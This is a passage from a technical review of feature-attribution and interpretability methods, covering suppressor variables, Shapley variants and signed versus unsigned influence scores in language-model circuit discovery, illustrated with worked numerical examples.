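Wilming and colleagues worked out what many attribution methods return for the optimal model. The table applies several of these methods to f = x₁ − 0.8x₂.

| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −0.8 |
| Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 | x₁ | −0.8x₂ |
| Rise in mean squared error when the feature's weight is set to 0 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
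| Rise in mean squared error after shuffling the feature's values | 3.28 | 1.28 |
| Pattern (covariance between the feature and the output) | 1.36 | 0 |

LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one example, also gives x₂ a non-zero score. Counterfactual explanations, which find the smallest change to the input that would reverse the decision, do too, because that change involves both features. FIRM is among the methods that give x₂ a score of 0. It measures how much the model's average output varies with one feature, and for x₂ that average is always 0.

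Shapley values depend on how the method fills in the features it treats as unknown. Marginal Shapley values draw these features independently of the known ones and give x₂ a score of −0.8x₂. Conditional Shapley values account for the correlations in the data, so learning x₂ first does not change the expected output. But learning x₂ after x₁ usually does, and the score includes both cases, so x₂ still usually gets a nonzero score.

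Wilming and colleagues attribute the zero scores to those methods' use of the correlations in the data. Conditional Shapley values use the correlations too but are not zero, so this explanation is not sufficient. Pattern and FIRM return 0 because they also relate each feature to the output on its own, without holding the other feature fixed.

Another possible remedy is to remove the correlations before training. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tried five such transformations on the same two-feature problem. Only partial regression, which replaces each feature with the part that the others cannot predict linearly, gave the suppressor a weight of 0, and they note that this does not carry over to more features. Even with two features, changing the original x₂ alone still changes the prediction, because the transformed x₁ is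 x₁ − 0.8x₂ and the subtraction now happens before the model.

### A benchmark with known signal pixels

An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023), tested the methods on larger inputs, images of 8 × 8 pixels generated from three components. A signal that depended on the class appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, a distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right, and correlated noise covered the whole image. A classifier could use the upper right corner to remove the distractor from the upper left, even though the upper right alone gave no information about the class.

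They made 100 data sets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. They took the absolute value of each attribution and tested whether pixels containing the signal scored higher than the others. One of their measures was the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen pixel without signal, which is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect method.

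At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. Pattern, FIRM and two related methods for neural networks came close to a perfect score. LIME and the shuffling methods stayed at about 0.6, and SHAP (an approximation to Shapley values) scored in between. Shuffling gave the upper right corner, which contained no signal, much more importance than the lower left, which contained the signal without the distractor.

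These results show that many attribution maps locate the signal poorly. The maps may still describe the classifiers accurately, because the benchmark counts a high score in the upper right corner as an error even if the classifier relies heavily on those pixels. The benchmark also contains strong suppressors by design, and Wilming and colleagues say that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and probably varies between applications.

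### Association with the target or use by the model

Whether a high score for a suppressor is an error depends on what importance means. Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should give non-zero importance only to features that are statistically associated with the target. They call this the *statistical association property* and argue that people assume it when they read an explanation. A doctor who sees that age was important to a diagnosis may conclude that age is related to the disease, or may reject an accurate model because they know it is not.

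Suppressor variables also make it unclear what it means for a model to "use" a feature. Suppose a hiring test scores members of one group 5 points too low, and a model corrects this by adding 5 points for that group. The model's non-zero weight on group membership removes a bias. In the lending model, the weight on gender created a gap between men and women with the same income. An auditor can't distinguish these cases by the size of the weight.

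Other researchers judge attributions by what the model uses. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) requires attributions to cover the features that a model uses, so that people can understand and check its reasoning. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020) proposes that a method should give a score of 0 only to features that don't affect the model's output. For f = x₁ − x₂, this rule forbids a score of 0 for x₂, but the statistical association property requires it, so no method can satisfy both.

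Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values should depend on the application. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values. The predicted risk fell much further when they ranked features by marginal values than by conditional ones. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional values identified more of the 40, because they spread credit over correlated genes that the fitted model had ignored.

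This division does not settle the question of suppressors, since both kinds of Shapley value give them non-zero scores. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) draws a finer distinction by defining several ways in which a feature can be irrelevant. In f = x₁ − x₂, x₂ is relevant to the model's output and helps predict the target once x₁ is known, but is irrelevant to the target on its own. Raskutti and colleagues recommend judging each method by the kind of relevance it is meant to measure. By that standard, the gradient and Pattern are both correct about x₂, and it is a mistake to read one as if it measured what the other does.

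Haufe and colleagues partly agree. They accept that a developer may want to know every feature a model uses, for example to remove the unused ones, and that different users need different explanations. But they object that researchers often present attributions as evidence about the data when the methods support conclusions only about the model.

### Shapley values with causal context

Testing each feature separately for association with the target can miss important features. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of two independent features that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a target that is 1 only when they differ. Knowing either feature alone leaves the chance that the target is 1 at 50%, but the two together determine the target exactly. The statistical association property would require a score of 0 for both features.

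Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, therefore look for a method that considers features together without giving credit to suppressors. In their main example, a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test, and the measured blood glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise,

where C is the carbohydrate eaten, and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not. C and Y are independent. Suppose G is 130. If the patient ate 100 grams of carbohydrate, the expected reading without diabetes is 125, so diabetes is very unlikely. If the patient ate 10 grams, the expected reading is 89 without diabetes and 129 with it, so diabetes is very likely. Ordinary Shapley values therefore associate a large breakfast with a lower risk of diabetes, although one breakfast has no effect on whether the patient has the disease.

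Glucose is a *collider*, a variable with two separate causes. Once we know its value, evidence for one cause is evidence against the other, even if the causes are independent. Martin and Haufe avoid this by treating the other features as if an experimenter had set them. They define the importance of a feature Xⱼ in the context of a set of features S as

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)],

where E is the expected value and do(S) means that an experimenter fixes the features in S, which cuts them off from their usual causes. Averaging over all possible sets S with the usual Shapley weights gives the *cc-Shapley value*, short for causal context.

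If an experimenter sets the glucose level, it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes. Knowing what the patient ate then gives no information about diabetes, so C scores 0. If the experimenter fixes breakfast instead, glucose still depends on diabetes and becomes easier to interpret. The benefit of adjusting for breakfast therefore counts toward the importance of glucose. In the example with two features that must differ, both features correctly receive non-zero scores.

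In another simulated example, ordinary Shapley values associated a high body mass index with a lower risk of diabetes, and cc-Shapley values reversed the association. But the cc-Shapley method needs a correct causal graph, which researchers often do not have, and the number of sets S doubles with each additional feature. The method also measures how features relate to the target, so it does not replace a description of how a particular model uses them.

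### When the subtraction fails

That description matters if only one feature changes, as with the clerical error in the lending example. If x₁ and x₂ in the original example come from two sensors and the second starts to read 2 too high, the model's output becomes z − 2. This is always negative, so the model's accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

The absolute derivative of 1 for x₂ correctly measures this dependence, which is necessary to keep the noise out of the model's predictions, but it does not imply that x₂ is associated with the target.

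## Signed and unsigned influence in language-model circuits

A *circuit* is a small set of parts inside a language model that together produce one behavior, such as completing an acronym. Researchers usually find circuits by scoring a model's components, or the connections between them, and discarding those with low scores. Many of these scores leave out signs, and whether a score measures net or gross influence affects which parts end up in the circuit.

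### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use attribution graphs to show how a language model arrives at its next token (a word or part of a word) on a single prompt. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so the researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to approximate the model's neuron layers using units called *features*. Only about a hundred features are active at each token, and many have a recognizable meaning, such as the word "digital".

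The nodes of the graph are the active features, the input tokens, the logits of likely output tokens, and error nodes, which stand for activity that the transcoder fails to reproduce. The edge from a feature s to a node t has the weight

a_s · w_st,

where a_s is the activation of s and w_st is the derivative of t's input with respect to that activation. Ameisen and colleagues calculate these derivatives with the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at their values on the prompt. The input to a feature is then the sum of the edges that arrive at it, so a feature with incoming edges of +5 and −2 has an input of 3.

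A signal can travel from one feature to another through many combinations of attention heads, and the edge weight w_st is the sum of the signed contributions from all these routes. Opposing routes within an edge therefore cancel before any later step takes an absolute value, but opposing chains of several edges do not.

### How pruning works

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it:

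1. They replace every edge weight with its absolute value, then divide the edges arriving at each node by their total, so that they sum to 1. A is the table of these normalised weights.
2. They multiply the weights along every chain of edges and add up the products. Chains of two edges are in A², chains of three are in A³, and so on, so the total is B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.
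3. They score each node by its influence on the output logits in B, weighting each logit by the probability of its token.
4. They keep the highest-scoring nodes, up to about 80% of the total score.
5. They score each remaining edge by its normalised weight times the score of the node it leads to, and keep the edges that make up about 98% of that total.

This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. On one acronym prompt, the 80% threshold kept 55 nodes, while a 95% threshold kept 236. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep graphs readable.

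The numbers in B can be read as probabilities for a random walk that starts at an output and moves backwards, choosing among the incoming edges at each node with probabilities equal to their normalised weights. A node's influence on that output is the probability that the walk visits it, so it can't exceed 1, unlike a gross total over paths. Normalising does not restore the signs lost by taking absolute values.

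### A graph with two cancelling paths

Suppose a feature s has edges of +1 to two features, p and q. The edge from p to the output is +1 and the edge from q to the output is −1. Every feature has an activation of 1. After normalisation, s supplies all the input to p and to q, and p and q each supply half of the output's absolute input. The unsigned influence of s is therefore 1 · ½ + 1 · ½ = 1, the highest possible value. The signed total is 1 · 1 + 1 · (−1) = 0, and switching s off would not change the output.

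A further feature, r, has a single edge of +0.5 to the output. The output is then 0.5, and all of it comes from r in the sense that s, p and q together add nothing.

| Feature | Unsigned influence | Change in output if switched off |
|---|---|---|
| s | 0.8 | 0 |
| p | 0.4 | −1 |
| q | 0.4 | +1 |
| r | 0.2 | −0.5 |

Pruning would remove r first and s last, although switching off r changes the output and switching off s does not.

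Ameisen and colleagues also mention a variant that sets negative weights to 0 instead of taking absolute values. In this graph, it would remove q and give s an influence of ⅔, so s would still appear important. The variant also discards any chain with two negative edges, even though a feature that inhibits an inhibitor raises the output.

### What the validation tested

To check their influence scores, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features on 20 prompts. They first measured how much removing each feature changed the model's output probabilities. Influence predicted the size of this change better than the feature's direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation.

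They then measured how much removing one feature changed the activation of later features. They took the absolute value of each change, because influence has no sign, and compared the ranking of the changes with the ranking by influence. The average Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 means the rankings are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated.

This is good evidence that unsigned influence is a useful general guide. Pairs of features whose paths cancel would have high influence but a small ablation effect, and Ameisen and colleagues report relatively few such points in their plots for three prompts. However, an average correlation can be high even when all the top scores are wrong. If influence ranks 1,000 pairs perfectly, except that the 20 with the highest influence have the smallest real effects because their paths cancel, the Spearman correlation is still 0.88. A pruned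 graph would show mostly those 20 pairs.

The ablation method also limits what the correlation can show. When Ameisen and colleagues removed a feature, they fixed the outputs of three neuron layers, starting with the feature's own, at precomputed values. This blocks some of the indirect effects. They point out that direct effects in such experiments are almost certain to agree with the graph, because both come from the same weights. A direct edge is already a net figure, so part of the agreement comes from pairs with no separate chains to cancel. Testing cancellation would require selecting the pairs whose signed and unsigned totals differ most and comparing both totals with the ablation effects.

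### Reasons to keep both halves of an opposing pair

Ignoring signs is still reasonable when deciding which nodes to display. If pruning ranked nodes by the size of their net effect, s would score 0 in the example above and be removed. The graph would then show p and q pushing in opposite directions, but not what activates them. If pruning removed only q, s would wrongly appear to raise the output by 1.

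Signed totals are also sensitive to errors in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues compared how small changes affect the original model and the approximation that the graph describes. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), and the discrepancies grew in later layers. If two chains contribute +10 and −10 and each could be off by 20%, the signed total could be anything from −4 to 4, while the gross total would be between 16 and 24. A signed total of 0 in the graph is therefore weak evidence that the feature has no effect in the model.

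A third reason is that the score covers several outputs. When the model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features related to basketball raise the logit for "basketball" and lower the logit for "football". Adding these effects with their signs would make the features look less important, even though both effects favor the same answer.

The graph omits inactive features, so it can miss one side of a conflict even when signs are ignored. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress features that represent being unable to answer. This suppression can be complete, in which case the graph for a question about Michael Jordan omits them. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing that prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

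A sensible compromise is to choose nodes by unsigned influence and print the signed total beside each one. Readers would then see that node s is part of the mechanism but has no net effect.

### Adding paths with their signs

The pruning formula also works with signed weights. In *SCAN*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use it to find which features to edit when changing a fact that a model has learned. They define A with signed scores, so opposing chains cancel in B. They then rank nodes from highest total to lowest, which puts the nodes that most strongly suppress the output last.

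Multiplying edge weights along a chain gives the correct signed contribution only if the intermediate features have an activation of 1, as in the example above. Each edge weight already includes the activation of the feature it starts from, so the product contains an extra factor for each intermediate feature's activation. Suppose that s has an activation of 1 and that p now has an activation of 2. The chain through p has edge weights of 2 and 2, and the chain through q has edge weights of 1 and −2. The derivatives along the chains contribute +2 and −2, which cancel, but the products of the edge weights are 4 and −2, which sum to 2. Dividing the weight of each edge that enters an intermediate feature by that feature's activation removes the extra factor.

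*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) makes a general argument for signed path sums. An older way to trace influence through attention layers calculates the maximum flow through the network, as if it were a system of pipes. This method would have to discard signs because flow capacities can't be negative, and it measures how much influence could get through instead of how much does. With signed contributions, the chain rule guarantees that paths add up correctly even when they share edges. Oskin calls ranking by signed path sums the natural next step, but the experiments rank components only by their direct contributions to the output.

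Those experiments show how much depends on the sign. Oskin trained a model with the same architecture as GPT-2 small and divided it into 46,080 components, each a neuron or one channel of an attention head. The logit of the predicted token is the sum of their signed contributions plus a share that comes directly from the input. For each of three definitions of the total, Oskin counted how many of the strongest components it takes to reach 90% of it.

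| Definition of the total | Components needed (median of 115 predictions) |
|---|---|
| Signed sum | 53 |
| Sum of positive contributions | 11,974 |
| Sum of absolute contributions | 23,971 |

The 53 components provide only about 4% of the total positive contribution to the predicted token, so Oskin's conclusion that a few dozen components carry a typical prediction needs qualification. The negative contributions in this model typically add up to 20 times the signed sum, so the positive ones add up to about 21 times it. The 53 components account for 90% of the signed sum only if we assume that the other positive contributions are the ones that cancel the negative ones.

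The net-to-gross ratio is about 1/41, or 0.024. If 46,080 contributions had equal size and random sign, the ratio would be even lower, about 0.004, so the low ratio is not evidence that some components are organised to oppose the prediction. Oskin looked for groups of components that specifically hold back a competing token and found none.

Removing components gives more direct evidence. Oskin removed the components with the highest signed contributions and, separately, those with the highest absolute contributions, then divided the fall in the predicted token's logit by the average absolute change in the other logits. With 4, 16 and 64 components removed, the ratios were 3.6, 5.1 and 5.5 for the signed ranking, and 2.0, 2.9 and 3.2 for the absolute ranking. The signed ranking is clearly better for finding components that support a prediction. But a rise in the logit lowers the ratio, so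 the absolute ranking scores worse for selecting strong negative components. For an experimenter looking for any component that moves the logit, a rise would also be a success.

Ranking components by signed contribution was not enough to find a set that could produce the prediction on its own. A search found sets, with a median size of eight components, that still produced the same token when Oskin zeroed every other component at that position. The eight components with the highest signed contributions produced it only 7% of the time.

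Signed sums also depend on what we compare each component with. In one retrained copy of the model, four attention channels had a very large and almost constant output at every position. They dominated the signed sum, so the number of components needed fell to one or two. After Oskin subtracted each component's average output, the number was 94.

### Which edges belong in a circuit

Automated circuit discovery usually works with larger parts, such as attention heads and whole neuron layers, and with the edges between them. In *edge attribution patching*, which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced, the score of an edge is

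(e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e,

where e is the signal on the edge, e′ is the signal on an altered prompt, and L measures performance on the task. The score estimates how much L would change if e′ replaced e. They keep the edges with the largest absolute scores. On two of three tasks, this recovered circuits that researchers had mapped by hand better than a slower method did. The scores themselves were rough estimates. On one task they explained only 27% of the variation in the effects that Syed and colleagues measured by actually replacing the signals.

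Ranking by absolute score selects edges that hurt performance as well as edges that help. Some heads in GPT-2, for example, lower the logit of the correct name when the model has to identify the recipient of a gift. Whether such heads belong in the circuit depends on its purpose. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark therefore uses two measures, which Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, describe. Both use *faithfulness*, the share of the full model's performance that the circuit reproduces, for circuits of increasing size:

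- The **circuit performance ratio** is the area under the faithfulness curve, so higher is better. The benchmark ranks edges by signed score for this measure.
- The **circuit-model distance** is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. It rewards circuits that behave like the full model, including its mistakes, and the benchmark ranks edges by absolute score.

A circuit can have a faithfulness above 1 if it leaves out parts that hurt the full model. Suppose a model has five edges that contribute +4, −3.5, −3, +2.9 and +2.6 to its performance, for a total of 3, and a circuit may contain three of them.

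| Rule | Edges kept | Performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest signed scores | +4, +2.9, +2.6 | 9.5 | 3.17 |
| Largest absolute scores | +4, −3.5, −3 | −2.5 | −0.83 |
| Two highest positive scores, then the largest absolute score | +4, +2.9, −3.5 | 3.4 | 1.13 |

The signed rule performs best. The absolute rule selects too many negative edges here, although it should give the best match to the full model. Nikankin and colleagues observed that absolute ranking can do this in real models and proposed the rule in the last row, which reserves a minimum share of the circuit for positive edges.

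An edge's score can change sign from one sample of the data to another. One study recalculated the scores on ten samples and found that 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 had both positive and negative scores on the gift-recipient task, as did 6.5% of the edges in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. The study suggests that these edges have noisy scores and discards them with a filter that keeps an edge only if its average score is reliably above or below a threshold.

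An unstable sign can also mean that an edge helps on some examples and hurts on others, so its effects cancel in the average. The filter would discard such an edge even if it matters on every example.

The filter is also less strict than it looks. Nikankin and colleagues divide the spread of the scores over resampled data sets by the square root of the number of resamples, but that spread already measures the uncertainty of the average. With ten resamples, their 95% interval therefore extends only 0.62 standard errors to each side of the average, instead of 1.96.

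Their third change replaces the benchmark's greedy selection, which adds edges step by step from the output backwards, with an integer program that looks for the connected set with the highest total score. They tested six combinations of three models and three tasks, and the table shows how many improved on the greedy method. They reported test results for only one combined method per measure.

| Change | Measure | Improved on validation data | Improved on test data |
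|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum share of positive edges | Distance | 3 of 6 | not reported |
| Integer program with minimum share | Distance | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Filter for unstable signs | Distance | 2 of 6 | not reported |
| Filter for unstable signs | Performance | 6 of 6 | not reported |
| Integer program with filter | Performance | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The filter consistently helps on the validation data when the aim is high performance, but it often hurts when the aim is to match the full model. For Qwen-2.5 on the gift-recipient task, it raised the distance from 0.025 to 0.285.

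The case for requiring a minimum share of positive edges is weaker. On the validation data, adding this requirement to the integer program changed the result in only two of the six combinations, both with Gemma-2. In both, the method did worse than the greedy method on the test data. The other reductions in distance were small, such as from 0.0308 to 0.0294 for GPT-2.

Nikankin and colleagues found that the integer program was much better at maximizing the total score but hardly improved faithfulness. They infer that the scores do not measure edges' true importance well. If so, better estimates of each edge's effect may help more than a better rule for combining signs.

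### When cancellation hides a component

While absolute Jacobian sensitivity can overstate a component's effect, attribution patching for single components can miss a real effect because it adds up signed paths. Kramár and colleagues traced some of these misses to components whose direct effect on the output nearly cancels their indirect effect through later layers.

Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9.5, so the true total effect is 0.5. The gradient only approximates the indirect effect. If it overestimates the size of that effect by 5%, the estimate is −9.975 and the estimated total is 0.025, a twentieth of the true value. The signed sum is still the right quantity, but cancellation makes small errors in its terms large relative to the total.

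In 2024, Kramár and colleagues proposed *GradDrop* to disrupt the cancellation. For each of the model's L layers, it blocks the gradient through that layer, which removes every path through the layer, and recalculates the estimate. It then adds the absolute values of the L estimates and divides the sum by L − 1, because blocking the component's own layer always gives an estimate of 0.

In the example, suppose the component is in the first of five layers and its whole indirect effect passes through the third. Blocking the first layer gives 0, blocking the third gives 10, and blocking each of the other three gives 0.025. GradDrop's score is (0 + 10 + 3 · 0.025)/4, or about 2.5. This score is a hundred times the original estimate, which makes the component much harder to miss, but it is also five times the true effect. With 36 layers, the score would be 0.31. If the two effects cancelled exactly,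 GradDrop would still give the component a positive score even though it had no net effect.

GradDrop therefore brings back some of the error of gross scores. Kramár and colleagues accept this because they use the scores only to decide which components to test first. They then replace each component's activation and measure the real effect. This test reveals any score that was too high, but a component whose score was too low might never be tested.

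To check whether cancellation was the cause, they divided the absolute value of each component's direct effect by that of its total effect. A ratio well above 1 means that indirect effects offset much of the direct effect. In Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, the three worst misses among neurons that GradDrop corrected on a prompt about Barcelona had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median for neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. The first two ratios support the explanation. The third neuron had no direct effect for indirect effects to cancel, although several indirect paths might have cancelled one another.

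GradDrop is most useful for a single pair of prompts. Paths that cancel on one pair often do not cancel on another, so averaging over many pairs reduces cancellation even without GradDrop. Kramár and colleagues also leave GradDrop out of the version of their method that scores edges, because opposing paths can be separate edges in that version. For attention heads, most of the improvement came from a different correction, which recalculates the attention weights instead of relying on their gradient.

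### When other components compensate

Removing a component can also understate its contribution in the intact model. Suppose a component adds 10 to a logit directly, and a later component adds 6 more than usual when the first is missing. Removing the first component then lowers the logit by only 4. The first component has a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect of −6, because it normally reduces the later component's contribution by 6.

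The 10 is the component's direct effect, or what it writes to the output in the intact model, while the 4 is its total effect, or how much the output would fall without it. Kramár and colleagues use the total effect as their standard and note that it gives less weight to components when later ones compensate for their removal. Direct effects are easy to calculate for every component, but they miss components that act only through others. For example, a component at an earlier token has no direct effect on the prediction at the last token.

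Derivatives can also miss compensation if the later component responds only after the first has become much weaker, because the gradient at the original activation does not include that response. Attribution patching would then estimate an effect of 10, although removing the first component lowers the logit by only 4. The same problem occurs in the network that computes a minimum.

More recent measurements suggest that compensation is substantial. When Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 components with the highest signed contributions, the predicted token's logit fell by only 42%, 50% and 47% of the sum of those contributions, respectively. Oskin attributes the difference to the remaining components, which produce different outputs once the others are removed. These results can't be compared directly with those for Pythia, because Oskin's method assumes that each neuron layer reads the output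 of the attention layer before it, and in Pythia the two run in parallel.

Some of the shortfall may arise, more simply, because removing components makes the model's final internal state smaller. The last normalisation step then divides by a smaller number, which changes the scale of all the logits. On the original GPT-2, this distortion was so strong that removing components that supported a token could raise its logit. Oskin therefore recommends measuring damage by the margin between the predicted token and its closest competitor.

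## How to check a gradient-magnitude score

A gradient-magnitude score can be correct and still not measure what a researcher wants to know. The table matches five common questions with scores. The last column gives each score for f = 5a − 4b, where a and b are readings from two sensors that agree in every example, so f always equals the shared reading.

| Question | Score | For f = 5a − 4b |
|---|---|---|
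| What happens if one input changes alone? | Absolute partial derivative | 5 for a, 4 for b |
| What happens if inputs move as they do in the data? | Directional derivative | 1 |
| Are there opposing mechanisms behind the effect? | Positive and negative totals, reported separately | +5 and −4 |
| Which inputs matter over a whole dataset? | Mean absolute net derivative | 5 for a, 4 for b, 1 for the shared reading |
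| What does a large change do? | Finite intervention: change the input and rerun the model | −3 if both readings fall from 3 to 0 |

The two readings never move in opposite directions while both sensors work, so the sum of the absolute derivatives, 9, does not appear in the last column.

### The net-to-gross ratio

The ratio |Σc| / Σ|c| is the cheapest check. In a ReLU network it takes two backward passes: an ordinary one, which gives the net derivative G, and one with absolute weights, which gives gross sensitivity T. The same passes also give the positive total P and the size of the negative total N. Since P − N = G and P + N = T,

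P = (T + G)/2 and N = (T − G)/2.

Suppose an input reaches the output through three hidden units. The weights multiply to +6 along the first path, −4 along the second and −10 along the third, but the third unit is off. Then P = 6, N = 4, G = 6 − 4 = 2 and T = 6 + 4 = 10, so the ratio G/T is 0.2. The pass with absolute weights must keep each unit on or off as in the original network. Rerunning the whole network with absolute weights may turn the third unit on and raise T to 20.

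*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) proves that every gradient of a ReLU network is the difference between two non-negative totals, P and N. A path counts towards P if it has an even number of negative weights and towards N if it has an odd number. For transformers, the paper holds attention patterns and normalisation statistics fixed, so the resulting totals leave out any effect of the input on attention.

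A low ratio needs a benchmark, because random weights alone produce a lot of cancellation and a finer division into paths can lower the ratio further. An untrained network with the same architecture, divided in the same way, is a natural benchmark. The ratio also depends on the slopes at one input point. If a unit is off at that point, the paths through it contribute nothing, so the ratio cannot show that strong inputs of opposite sign turned it off.

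### Positive and negative parts

A ratio of 0.2 can come from totals of 6 and 4 or from totals of 0.006 and 0.004, so it is better to report the two totals as well. Several attribution methods also keep positive and negative contributions separate. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that RevealCancel, Deep Taylor and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) have a common form. Each splits the change in a unit's output into a positive and a negative component and distributes the two separately among the inputs.

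*Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) splits an entire trained ReLU network into two streams and recovers the original output by subtracting one from the other. Neither stream's output ever falls when its inputs rise. The split leaves the predictions unchanged but duplicates the weights in memory. It improved various measures of attribution quality, but no method was best on all of them, and the results depended heavily on which layer was used.

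Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, address the case that the ratio misses. In their example, a unit estimates the risk of a heart attack as ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂), where x₁ = 1 means the patient has chest pain and x₂ = 1 means the pain gets worse with breathing, which makes a heart problem less likely. With both symptoms, the unit's input is −0.1, so its output and both derivatives are 0. Net and gross sensitivity are therefore 0 too, although the output would be 0.9 without the second symptom.

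Their method, Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations (CAFE), keeps a positive and a negative score for every unit:

1. It compares each input with a reference value, here 0, and records the difference as a positive or negative score. Both symptoms start with a positive score of 1.
2. At a linear layer, positive weights preserve the sign of a score and negative weights reverse it. The unit receives a positive score of 0.9 and a negative score of 1.
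3. At an activation function, CAFE makes two estimates. One counts only effects that are visible in the output, which are 0 here. The other adds the effects that opposing inputs cancelled, which are 0.9 in each direction. A constant c between 0 and 1 sets the weight on the second estimate.
4. A backward pass divides the resulting scores among the inputs. With c = 1, x₁ receives 0.9 and x₂ receives −0.9. With c = 0.5, they receive 0.45 and −0.45.

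CAFE also reports a conflict score, the smaller of the total positive and total negative scores. Unlike the ratio, it shows how large the cancelling effects are.

CAFE takes about as long as other gradient-based methods, while sampling-based Shapley values take over ten times as long. Dejl and colleagues tested how well each method's scores predict how input changes affect the output. On home-equity loan data, CAFE with c = 0.5 had an error of 11.89 for small changes, compared with 13.81 for integrated gradients. On census income data, the errors were nearly equal, at 27.55 and 27.58. Setting c = 1 worked best on synthetic data with planted conflicts, but c = 0.5 generally worked better on real data. Counting every cancelled effect in full can therefore make the scores less accurate.

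Dejl and colleagues estimate that 49% of units in their ordinary networks and 30% in their transformers are involved in conflicts. They counted inactive units with nonzero inputs, which includes units whose inputs all contribute negatively. Those units have no conflict, so the figures may be too high.

The conflict score may also help detect a broken correlation. In an experiment that Dejl and colleagues describe as exploratory, a network learned to classify pairs of digits in which both digits predicted the label. When they replaced the bottom digit with a random one, the network's highest logit fell and the conflict score tended to rise. When they replaced it with a picture of clothing, the logit fell by a similar amount, but the conflict score rose less.

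### Projecting onto the data manifold

Neither the ratio nor the two totals take into account which input changes occur in the data. One remedy is to project the gradient onto the data manifold. At each input, the directions that stay on the manifold form its *tangent space*. If q₁, …, q_d are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span this space, and g is the gradient, the projected gradient is

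Pg = (q₁ · g)q₁ + … + (q_d · g)q_d.

For the two sensors, the only tangent direction is (1, 1)/√2. Projecting the gradient (5, −4) onto this direction gives (0.5, 0.5), whose entries sum to 1, the joint effect. In the disguised lending model, projection gives income and tax the same small weights as minimum-norm fitting does. Anders and colleagues show that two models have the same projected gradient if they agree everywhere on the manifold, so the bank's disguise does not change the projected gradient.

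The tangent space of real data is usually unknown, so Anders and colleagues estimated it in two ways. For images of handwritten digits and clothing, they fitted a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbours in the training data. This requires neighbours that are only small variations of the image. Their set of color photographs lacked such neighbours, so for those they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and used the directions in which its reconstructions change most. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for images of only 32 × 32 pixels, and they describe the task as computationally demanding and challenging for larger images.

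Small errors in the estimated tangent direction matter most when cancellation is strong. The sensor gradient has a component of 0.71 along the true tangent direction. If the estimate is off by 5 degrees, the measured component becomes 1.26 or 0.15, depending on which way it is off, because it then includes a small part of the much larger off-manifold gradient.

Even a perfect projection onto the data manifold can discard important information. In the suppressor example, x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η, where z is either 1 or −1. The data lie on two parallel lines, one for each class, and moving along either line changes only the noise η. The projected gradient of f = x₁ − x₂ is therefore 0 at every point, even though f always gives the correct class. The projected gradient measures changes within one piece of the manifold, so it misses the difference between pieces. It also doesn't show what would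 happen if a single sensor failed.

### Do gradients aligned with the data explain better?

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, propose that attributions are more structured and explanatory the more they lie in the tangent space. For an attribution E, they measure

‖PE‖ / ‖E‖,

the length of the projection divided by the length of the attribution. It is 1 if the attribution lies entirely in the tangent space. A random attribution scores about √(k/d) when a k-dimensional manifold lies in a d-dimensional input space. To know the manifold exactly, they used an autoencoder to generate images of digits from ten numbers each. The images had 1,024 pixels, so the random score was about 0.1.

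On all six datasets, which included chest X-rays and retinal photographs, plain gradients scored better than random. Three other methods scored higher than plain gradients: integrated gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. In a user study, participants found the tangent part of an attribution more structured than the perpendicular part. They also judged that gradients multiplied by the input highlighted objects better than plain gradients did.

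This is good evidence about how attribution maps look, but weaker evidence that they describe the model correctly. Bordt and colleagues note that the tangent part of any attribution looks structured, even if it does not explain the prediction. Tangent directions are small changes between realistic images, so they look like parts of images.

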